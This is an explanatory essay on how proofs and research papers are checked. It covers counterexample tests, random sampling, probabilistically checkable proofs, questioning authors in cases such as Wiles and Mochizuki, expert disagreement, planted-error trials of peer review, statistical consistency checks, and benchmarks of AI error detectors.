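One way to test a proof is to see whether the same argument would also prove something false. For example, a student might prove that √2 is not a fraction by supposing that √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so 2 divides a², and the student writes "therefore 2 divides a". Setting a = 2c gives b² = 2c², so 2 also divides b, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms. If 4 replaces 2 throughout, the same argument appears to prove that √4 is not a fraction, although √4 is 2. The step that fails is "4 divides a², therefore 4 divides a", since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The corresponding step for 2 is correct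 because 2 is prime, and the student has to say so. The test shows exactly which step needs a better reason, but it doesn't show that the original conclusion is false.

The most famous use of this test in recent years concerned P versus NP, the main open problem in theoretical computer science. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Almost all experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about 100 pages that claimed to prove this.

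Deolalikar studied k-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false values for many variables so that they satisfy a long list of conditions. Each condition involves k variables, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". When the conditions are random and there are nearly as many as can be satisfied at once, the solutions form many widely separated clusters. Deolalikar argued that no fast algorithm could produce solutions with such a complicated structure.

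Critics asked why the argument wouldn't also apply to XORSAT, a problem in which each condition specifies whether an odd or even number of its variables must be true. The solutions of random XORSAT problems also form widely separated clusters, but a computer can find them quickly using the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. For example, if an odd number of x, y and z are true, and an even number of x and y are true, then z must be true. An argument that clusters make a problem hard would therefore wrongly prove that XORSAT is hard.

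Deolalikar could not point to a convincing step that worked for k-SAT and failed for XORSAT. Experts could therefore tell that the proof was at least incomplete, even if they had not followed its unusual mixture of statistical physics and logic. Neil Immerman, an expert on the kind of logic it used, then found serious flaws in the logic part of the proof. Within about two weeks after the manuscript appeared, most experts agreed that the approach had failed.

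Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had been confident much earlier that the proof was wrong. Before studying the manuscript in detail, he offered to add $200,000 of his own money to the million-dollar prize for the problem if Deolalikar won it. In 2008 he had published *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. Some of the signs concern the argument, such as an approach that seems to prove something much stronger and perhaps false, a conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions, or techniques that seem too weak for the problem. Others concern presentation, such as not using TeX, the typesetting program that most mathematicians use, or discussing the result's deep philosophical implications.

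After the Deolalikar episode, Aaronson wrote another list, this time of signs that a claimed proof about P versus NP is wrong. The first is that the author can't immediately explain why the proof doesn't also apply to easy problems such as XORSAT. Another is that the paper doesn't prove any weaker results along the way. These are much better tests than the ones about presentation, because any author can learn to use TeX, but explaining why the proof doesn't apply to XORSAT requires a real difference between XORSAT and the problem claimed to be hard.

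Mathematicians can also prepare such tests before anyone proposes a proof. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer access to an "oracle" that answers certain questions in a single step. They showed that P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others. An argument that works unchanged with every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, because it would prove something false for some oracles.

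Terence Tao constructed a similar test in 2014 for the Navier–Stokes problem, to which OpenAI has since published a solution. The problem asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The fluid's total kinetic energy cannot increase, which is an obvious basis for a proof that it stays smooth, but this doesn't stop the energy from concentrating in ever smaller regions. A copy of a flow at half the size and twice the speed has one eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it has half the total energy. It also goes through the same motion in a quarter of the time. Energy could therefore pass to smaller and smaller scales, faster each time, without exceeding the original total.

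Tao replaced the part of the equations that describes how the fluid carries itself along with an averaged version. The new equation still conserves energy and satisfies essentially the same general estimates that mathematicians use to bound the flow. He then proved that a solution of the new equation can start smooth and reach infinite speed in a finite time. A proof that real fluids stay smooth must therefore use some property that the averaged equation lacks, because a proof that used only conservation of energy and those estimates would also show, falsely, that Tao's solution stays smooth.

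This lets a checker reject a class of proofs without reading them in full. It doesn't apply to a proof that real fluids can develop infinite speeds, and a proof of smoothness that uses a finer property could still be wrong for another reason.

### How much does a random spot-check find?

Referees choose which steps to check, but suppose one picked them at random. If a proof has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the referee fully checks 20, the chance that the wrong step is among them is 20/200, or 10%.

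If ten steps are wrong, the first has 180 chances in 200 of lying outside the sample, the next has 179 in 199, and so on. The chance that the referee misses all ten is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34,

so she finds at least one of them about 66% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding an error, she would need to check 51 steps if ten are wrong, but 190 if only one is.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how common errors are, but it works badly for proofs because a single fatal error can invalidate the whole proof. The 10% figure is also optimistic, because the referee may check the step that contains an error and not recognise it, or the error may not be in any step. If an author forgets one of the possible cases, for example, every step on the page may be correct.

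An expert can do much better by choosing which steps to check. A referee who checks the 20 steps she finds most suspicious might catch the error half the time instead of 10% of the time. But nobody can calculate this rate in advance, because it depends on whether the error is in a step she finds suspicious.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos describe a calculation that mathematicians might make intuitively. If a reader assigns each step a probability of being correct, and the steps are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the whole proof is correct. For a proof with 200 steps, 99% confidence in each step gives a 13% chance, while 99.9% confidence gives 82%. A reader therefore needs extreme confidence in each step to be confident in a long proof.

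A theorem can be much more likely to be true than its proof is to be free of errors, because authors can repair many wrong steps. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors although most published theorems are true. The estimate of one half should not be taken too literally, because one of its sources is a remark, quoted by Greiffenhagen, that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* made "somewhat in jest".

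### Random checks with a guarantee

For some kinds of claim, a random check catches every possible error with a known probability. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple example in the 1970s. Suppose that someone claims that the product of two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, is C. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test takes about three million:

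1. Choose a list r of random zeros and ones, with one entry for each column.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers. If they differ, C is wrong.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose that the claimed C has 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

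| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

Half of the choices expose the error, and at least half do for any wrong C of any size. If column j of C is wrong, we can pair the possible lists so that the two in each pair differ only in their jth entry. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr by the error in column j. The difference therefore can't be zero for both lists, so at least one exposes the error.

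Repeating the test with new random lists halves the chance of a false pass each time, so after 20 rounds that chance is less than one in a million. If one entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 product is wrong, checking 20 random entries finds it only once in 50,000 attempts. Casting out nines is also quick, but it never catches swapped digits, whereas repeated rounds of Freivalds' test are likely to catch any error in C. The guarantee holds only if whoever produced C didn't know the random lists in advance. Someone who knew that the checker would use only (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

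In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several other computer scientists proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. It shows that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading the same small number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof rewritten this way always passes. If the statement has no proof within the allowed length, any purported proof fails the test at least half the time. Repeating the test enough times makes a false pass as unlikely as the checker wants.

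The rewriting spreads every error across the whole text. Any four numbers can determine a polynomial of degree at most 3, such as 2x³ + x + 5. Suppose the author writes down its values at 1,009 points, using remainders after division by the prime 1,009. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than three points, so changing even one of the four numbers changes at least 1,006 of the 1,009 values. A single random look-up then reveals the change more than 99% of the time.

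A probabilistically checkable proof encodes the lines of a formal proof as values of a polynomial. An equation between polynomials expresses the requirement that each line follows from earlier ones. If one line doesn't follow, the two sides of the equation differ at most points, so a few look-ups will probably find a difference. Further look-ups test whether the author wrote down values of a polynomial or numbers chosen to pass the first test.

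Ordinary papers don't have this form. If step 137 of a 200-step proof is wrong, the other steps usually look exactly as they would if it were right, so a reader who checks only those steps will usually miss the error. A computer also can't encode the paper as written, because it needs a formal proof with exact rules for what counts as a valid step, and mathematicians deliberately leave out steps that their readers can supply.

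Once a proof has been written formally, there is usually little reason to sample it, because a proof checker can verify every step. Random look-ups are more useful when whoever checks the proof has much less computing power than its author. Some cryptocurrencies use related methods to confirm that another computer ran a program correctly without running it again. A mathematician would also learn very little from a few symbols of an encoded proof. All nine mathematicians whom Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed said they read proofs for ideas they could use in their own research.

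## What can be learned by questioning the author?

A reader who can't follow a step in a proof can ask the author to explain it. This usually takes much less work than checking every step, because the author does most of the explaining.

A teacher asks the student who proved that √2 is not a fraction why 2 must divide a if it divides a², which the proof didn't explain. The student answers that 2 is prime. The teacher then asks whether the proof would also work for √6, since 6 is not prime. Someone who understands the proof can soon see that it would. If 6 divides a², then 2 and 3 both divide a², so both divide a, and therefore 6 does too. A student who had only memorised "because 2 is prime" would probably say that the proof fails for √6.

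The student committed to a reason in the first answer, and the second question tested that reason on a case the student hadn't prepared. Someone who understands an argument can easily work out the answers to many such questions, while a bluffer has to invent each answer and keep it consistent with the earlier ones. Proposals to have AI systems cross-examine each other in debates rely on the same difference. The physicist Matthew Schwartz questioned Claude in a similar way while supervising its work on a calculation.

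### The question Wiles could not answer

Authors who are sincerely wrong can also give consistent answers, so the questioner has to recognise when an answer isn't good enough. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers, including Nick Katz of Princeton.

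Katz and a French colleague, Luc Illusie, spent two months going through every logical step of Katz's part. When they couldn't follow one, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent a fix. According to Nautilus, Wiles sent an explanation in late August that didn't satisfy them, and when he looked more closely he saw a gap in the argument. He needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and he hadn't fully proved it.

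The repair looked easy at first but took a year. In September 1994 Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor found another way to prove the theorem. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, points out that their paper avoids the gap rather than closing it.

Katz had attended Wiles's lectures on this part of the proof earlier in 1993 without noticing the problem. With the manuscript, he could stop at each line and keep asking until he understood it. He could do this without knowing where the error was, but he had to know the subject well enough to reject a plausible explanation from one of its leading experts. Good answers to his earlier questions did not guarantee that the proof was correct, since every answer he had received by early August was good.

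### Five days in Kyoto

Questioning was much less conclusive for the *abc* conjecture, which concerns positive whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but not always. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture is that, for any power greater than 1, c exceeds that power of the product in only finitely many cases.

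In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of the abc conjecture that relied on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. The proof is 600 pages long (Yirka, 2020, *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published*), and most number theorists who tried to read it gave up. Doubters hesitated to say that it had a problem because they couldn't point to a definite error (Quanta Magazine, 2018, *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*).

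In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto to question Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Judging by the schedule Mochizuki (2019) published, the four talked for 23 to 30 hours over five days.

After discussions with their hosts that they called constructive, Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that "there is no proof". They thought small changes could not fix the problem, which they located near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third of Mochizuki's four papers. The theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects, including the real numbers, and compares sizes measured in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that one could treat the copies as a single object by including the conversion factors between them, much as one can put lengths in inches and centimetres on one scale. They said that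 including these factors made the inequality Mochizuki needed too weak to be useful.

Mochizuki replied that treating the copies as one changes the theory. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), he complains that Scholze and Stix expressed vague doubts without rigorous proofs. In a later text, quoted in the physicist Peter Woit's blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Mochizuki wrote that the only justification he could find for treating the copies as one was "I don't see why not". Fesenko, a number theorist who supports him, says that Scholze and Stix examined their own oversimplified version of the theory.

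A questioner's simplification can lose something essential, but "I don't see why not" is a reasonable thing to say to someone who claims a proof. The questioner is asking the author for a case where treating the copies as the same leads to a wrong result. Mochizuki has written at length about why the copies must stay separate, but he has not persuaded most experts outside his circle. The visit still enabled the critics to name the step they rejected.

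In 2020 *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted the papers. Mochizuki is the journal's editor in chief, but it set up a separate committee without him to handle them. Woit, in *Latest on abc*, calls it unheard of for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts publicly maintain that it is flawed. He quotes Scholze as saying that his own judgment had not changed.

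In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) says that every assertion Scholze and Stix made is false, that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, and that Joshi's own work supplies a sound version of the theory. Mochizuki and Scholze had both rejected earlier versions of that work.

Mochizuki has since started to formalise his theory in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a preliminary progress report from April, includes only skeletal code for the disputed step. It presents Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as to verify it. The ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan also has a project to verify the theory in Lean, and acknowledges that mathematicians have not reached a consensus on it. To formalise the disputed step, Mochizuki would have to commit to exact definitions, which was the aim of the five days of questioning.

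### The Bogdanov affair

Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who had presented science programmes on French television, wrote papers about the state of the universe at the Big Bang. Grichka received a doctorate from the University of Burgundy in 1999. Igor's examiners did not pass his first thesis, but let him try again if he published three papers in refereed journals, so they were relying partly on the journals' referees. He published them and received his doctorate in 2002.

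John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, later posted referee reports on three of the Bogdanov brothers' papers. In *The Bogdanov Affair* (2004), Baez notes that two of the reports mainly summarise the paper and correct spelling and style. The referee for the *Classical and Quantum Gravity* paper also demanded many clarifications. The brothers, who passed this questioning, say in The Register's *Bogdanov brothers deny bogosity* (2002) that they worked for seven months to answer all the questions in the reports on that paper.

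In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the Bogdanov brothers' papers were a hoax, which the brothers denied. Baez then questioned them in public about what their terms meant. They had written about a "deep correspondence" between a physical theory and a topological field theory, which depends on the overall shape of space and time but not on distances. Baez asked which two theories they meant and how the correspondence worked. A specialist would have named both theories and given a rule for translating one into the other. The brothers replied that quantum field theory gives the physical content and topological field theory the topological content (Baez, 2002, *Dialog with the Bogdanovs (Part 3)*). Both are whole subjects, so the brothers had not said which theories they meant.

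The Bogdanovs were more specific about the Hamiltonian, H, the quantity that determines how a system changes over time. They claimed that a topological theory is "independent of H". In *Dialog with the Bogdanovs (Part 2)*, Baez answered that H is zero in the theory they described, which is a completely different claim. If everything in a shop is free, your bill is zero, but it still depends on the prices. When he asked them for any evidence that they understood the subjects they wrote about, they replied in *Dialog with the Bogdanovs (Part 5)* that "the subject is vast" and that they welcomed precise exchanges.

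Baez's questions were probably more effective than the referee's because Baez could compare the answers with standard definitions. An author can answer a request for clarification by adding text that may be as unclear as the original. The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* later said the paper did not meet their standards. Careful refereeing could have prevented its publication. Eli Hawkins, who refereed another of the brothers' papers for a different journal, recommended rejecting it.

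### Mistaken, bluffing or hard to follow

Wiles's answers were specific enough that errors could be found in them, and in December 1993 he publicly acknowledged the gap in his proof. The Bogdanovs' answers mostly became more general when Baez asked for details. This suggests bluffing but doesn't prove that they meant to deceive anyone. People who have learned a subject's vocabulary without its content may sincerely believe they understand it, and the brothers always defended their work as serious.

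An author can also be right and explain badly. In 1984 Louis de Branges circulated a book manuscript of several hundred pages containing a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which limits the coefficients of certain functions on a disc. He had announced incorrect results before, and few experts wanted to read the manuscript. He then went to Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists spent several months working through the argument with him. They confirmed the proof and helped shorten it considerably.

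De Branges was right but hard to follow, and he could easily have been mistaken for an author with nothing to say. Asking him about particular steps or small cases would have been more useful than asking him to rewrite the whole argument, since someone who understands a proof can usually answer such questions even if the manuscript is unreadable. Mochizuki's supporters think he is also right but hard to follow, and his critics think he is mistaken. Neither side has a good reason to call him a bluffer, because he has a strong record and answers questions in great detail.

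### How can an outsider choose between experts?

Scholze, Katz and Baez could judge the answers because they were experts. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert. He lists five sources of evidence, and the *abc* dispute is a hard test for all of them.

The novice can listen to the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice can't tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. As Baez's page *The Bogdanoff Affair* shows, the Bogdanovs claimed in one paper that existing physics could not satisfactorily explain Foucault's pendulum, whose swing appears to turn because the Earth rotates. A reader could check that claim against a mechanics textbook. Most statements in an expert dispute are esoteric, but a novice can still notice if one expert rebuts every objection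 and the other never does. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority*, which he considers inconclusive evidence of greater expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. In the *abc* dispute both sides have published replies, so this test doesn't help much.

Agreement from other experts is another source of evidence. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones, and a proof has a 50% chance of being correct. One endorsement raises that chance to 80%, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%. If the second expert just repeats the first one's opinion, the chance stays at 80%. Goldman therefore warns against just counting how many experts agree. Quanta Magazine mentions 12 to 18 mathematicians who had studied Mochizuki's proof in depth, but also quotes a remark that only people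 in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for it.

Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. The principle could fail when people choose carefully whom to follow, because the number of followers is then some evidence of the leader's reliability.

Credentials are also evidence, because they reflect what other experts thought of someone. They don't help a novice choose between Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, and Mochizuki, who was already highly respected for earlier work. A novice can also look for interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Mochizuki's position at the journal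 is a reason to give less weight to its acceptance of his proof, but his critics also have reputations at stake.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can predict an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place that day will be able to see whether the prediction was correct. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses must know something that novices don't. Track records also work well for judging doctors and engineers, but less well in pure mathematics, where a theorem seldom has a consequence that an untrained person can observe.

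*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that looking for such evidence reliably gives a novice a better-justified judgment. For *abc*, a novice at least doesn't have to choose between the experts, and can treat the conjecture as unproved because they disagree.

### What fluent answers show

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes. He could discuss their work with them, but he admits that he could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus. He calls this ability *interactional expertise*. Collins (2016) describes two tests of it in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*.

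In the first test, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions. Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them in writing, and nine others in the field tried to tell from the answers which of the two was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

In 2015 Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Markers saw the answers in random order and gave each one between 1 and 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

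| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists separated Collins and their own colleagues from everyone else, but the social scientists in the last column gave all four groups nearly the same marks. General training in physics was not always enough either. Two physicists from another university marked the answers later, and one gave scores that Collins describes as close to random. With so few markers, the exact scores mean little, but the difference between the first and last columns supports Goldman's worry that questions are of little use to someone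 who can't judge the answers.

Collins insists that he was not bluffing, and the specialists' marks support him. But the test measured only what a person can show in conversation. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) explains that the original test banned mathematical questions, that nobody asked personal ones, and that the answers were edited to remove obvious signs of style. A request to derive a formula would have exposed Collins at once. Fluent answers are therefore weak evidence that an author can do the research, and even weaker evidence that a particular result is correct.

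Fluent answers can also be out of date. In 2015, Collins answered a question about why a future detector should be underground. He thought his answer was right and the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been correct a decade earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds about the main source of disturbance.

Interactional expertise may be more useful for asking questions than for answering them. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to increase their light. It had not. He then asked whether some noise might depend on power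 recycling. Barish answered "Of course", but called such noise a technical problem that hard work could solve.

The questions made Barish state his claim more carefully, though his confidence proved justified when LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015. In his commentary on the transcript, Collins stops before his first question and invites readers to guess it. Collins says that readers who can't guess it understand less than he does, even if his clear explanations have made them feel that they understand as much.

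## How many errors do checkers actually find?

Katz's questions exposed the gap in Wiles's proof, but one success doesn't show how often expert checkers miss an error. Measuring that requires knowing where the errors are before the checking starts, so researchers usually plant errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report.

### Planted errors in medical papers

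The best-known trials with human reviewers come from medical journals. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors to 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two of the weaknesses on average.

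Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. During the trial, each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

Some of the reviewers received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package. They found about three major errors in the second paper, while the untrained group found about two. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent, according to a summary by ASAPbio, which works on peer review in biology. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

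Reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, so these low counts are probably not just the result of reviewers stopping once they had enough errors to reject a paper. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, where the way patients were assigned to treatments could have favoured one treatment. This can make a useless drug look effective. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers who let the paper through had little reason to leave out such a serious flaw if they had noticed it, so most of them probably missed it.

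All three trials used medical papers and mostly tested whether reviewers notice bad study design. A reviewer who misses two thirds of such errors might do much better or much worse when checking a mathematical proof.

### Do mathematicians agree on what is valid?

A similar trial in mathematics would need proofs whose validity is not in dispute. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it.

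The applied mathematicians may have missed the error because they checked less carefully, or they may have seen the same gap and considered it acceptable. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found evidence that standards matter. In the study, 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that many colleagues might not share their judgment of those two.

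A detection rate seems meaningful for ordinary proofs, but in unusual ones, a referee who appears to miss an error may have a different view of how much an author has to prove.

### Impossible averages and inconsistent p-values

Checkers can find some errors in published statistics by arithmetic alone. In 2016, Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced a test called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). It rules out a mean of 3.47 for 20 whole-number ratings, because the mean has to be a multiple of 0.05.

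The mean of 20 whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 0.05. Only 20 of every 100 two-decimal numbers are, so GRIM catches about 80% of random errors in such a mean. With 50 ratings the rate falls to 50%, and with 100 or more it is zero, because every two-decimal mean is possible.

A false alarm usually comes from a wrong assumption about the number of answers. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 could have given ratings that add up to 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. Or if each person answered three questions and the reported mean is the average of all 60 answers, those answers could add up to 208, and 208/60 also rounds to 3.47.

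GRIM flagged about half of 71 papers as containing at least one impossible mean, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*. Brown and Heathers obtained the data for nine of the flagged papers and confirmed at least one reporting error in each. This is good evidence that GRIM's false alarms are infrequent, although authors willing to share their data may not be typical.

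The program statcheck does a similar job for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The reported test statistic and its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) determine the p-value, so statcheck recalculates it and compares it with the reported one. If a paper reports t(28) = 1.90, p = .03, statcheck gets a p-value of about .07 and flags an inconsistency. This inconsistency is serious because the result is no longer significant.

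An author whose p-value is flagged by statcheck may have done nothing wrong. A one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, halves the p-value, so .06 becomes .03. Corrections for multiple tests raise it. An author who ran three tests might multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a lucky result, and would then report .06 where statcheck calculates .02. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, argued that the program cannot handle corrected p-values and would therefore flag careful authors' correct results as errors.

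Statcheck's developers found inconsistent p-values in roughly half of the psychology articles they examined, and in one article in eight the inconsistency changed a conclusion. In 2016 a researcher posted statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. *Statcheck response* (2016), the developers' reply in Retraction Watch, recounts that critics complained that false alarms could damage reputations and advised scientists not to use the program.

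The developers answered with a validation study, *the validity of the tool statcheck*. Depending on the settings and assumptions, statcheck caught between 85.3% and 100% of the inconsistencies and correctly passed between 96.0% and 100% of the consistent results. A reader who commented on Nuijten's post *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) counted 29 hits, 5 misses and 19 false alarms in the developers' sample. The 29 hits out of 34 inconsistencies match the developers' lower figure of 85.3%. By the same counts, only 29 of 48 alarms, or 60%, were correct. Most published p-values are consistent, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

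Schmidt calculated a much lower detection rate of 52% from the same study, according to a later critique, *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024). Part of the difference may come from results that statcheck never reads, since it recognises only those in the strict American Psychological Association format. It flags no errors in statistics written in other formats, which someone could easily mistake for a pass.

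### AI systems as error detectors

AI systems can look for many more kinds of error. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 author-acknowledged errors that had led to corrections or retractions. OpenAI's o3, the best model in May 2025, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its alarms matched a known error, so a user would have had to read about fifteen other alarms for each match.

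The benchmark counted any alarm outside its list of known errors as false, so it may have counted some real errors as false alarms. To check, experts reviewed the alarms that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on two of the papers. They found just one real error that was not on the list, a surface area in the wrong units. In a mathematics paper, both models raised alarms only in the one section that the actual gap didn't affect.

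o3 was much better at some errors than others. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated figures.

A year later, Google researchers reported far higher rates in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). They tested the systems on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors. Their tool, PAT, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

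Their comparison of these results with SPOT's 21.1% exaggerates the progress. The older score covers all kinds of errors, including the duplicated figures, and SPOT used a stricter grader. The newer model may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training, since the papers date from 2024 onwards. The improvement is probably still large, because 55.2% in one run is close to what o3 achieved in four runs on a similar set of errors.

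Jayaram and colleagues don't give the share of PAT's alarms that were correct in this test, but they surveyed authors who had tried an earlier version before submitting to two computer science conferences. Among those who answered, 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. False reports of errors in proofs were among the most common complaints.

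*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a much lower rate of false alarms for a GPT-5 system. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and a second tried to remove the false alarms. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes, or 83.2%. This is not directly comparable with o3's 6.1%, because the experts judged each alarm on its merits and counted minor mistakes too. A checker can also score high on this measure by reporting only the mistakes it is sure about.

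In the most detailed comparison, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. One was their own system, SKEPTHICAL, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check calculations. For some of the systems, the table shows the share of planted errors each found in the astrophysics papers.

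| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |

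Gemini found less than a third as many errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report as when given detailed instructions, so the results of AI review can depend heavily on the prompt. Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find for every system in the table except Gemini with the one-sentence request, which did even worse on mathematics. A reviewer who doesn't open the cited paper can only guess whether it was quoted correctly, and SKEPTHICAL was the only system forced to open it. SKEPTHICAL's advantage on citations disappeared in the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature. GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of all the errors in those papers and SKEPTHICAL found 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

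Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on copies of the papers without the planted errors. False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. But AI models planted the errors, did most of the judging and decided which complaints were clear enough to count as alarms. The judge models came from the same three companies as most of the reviewers, and the comparison with a human annotator covered only one paper.

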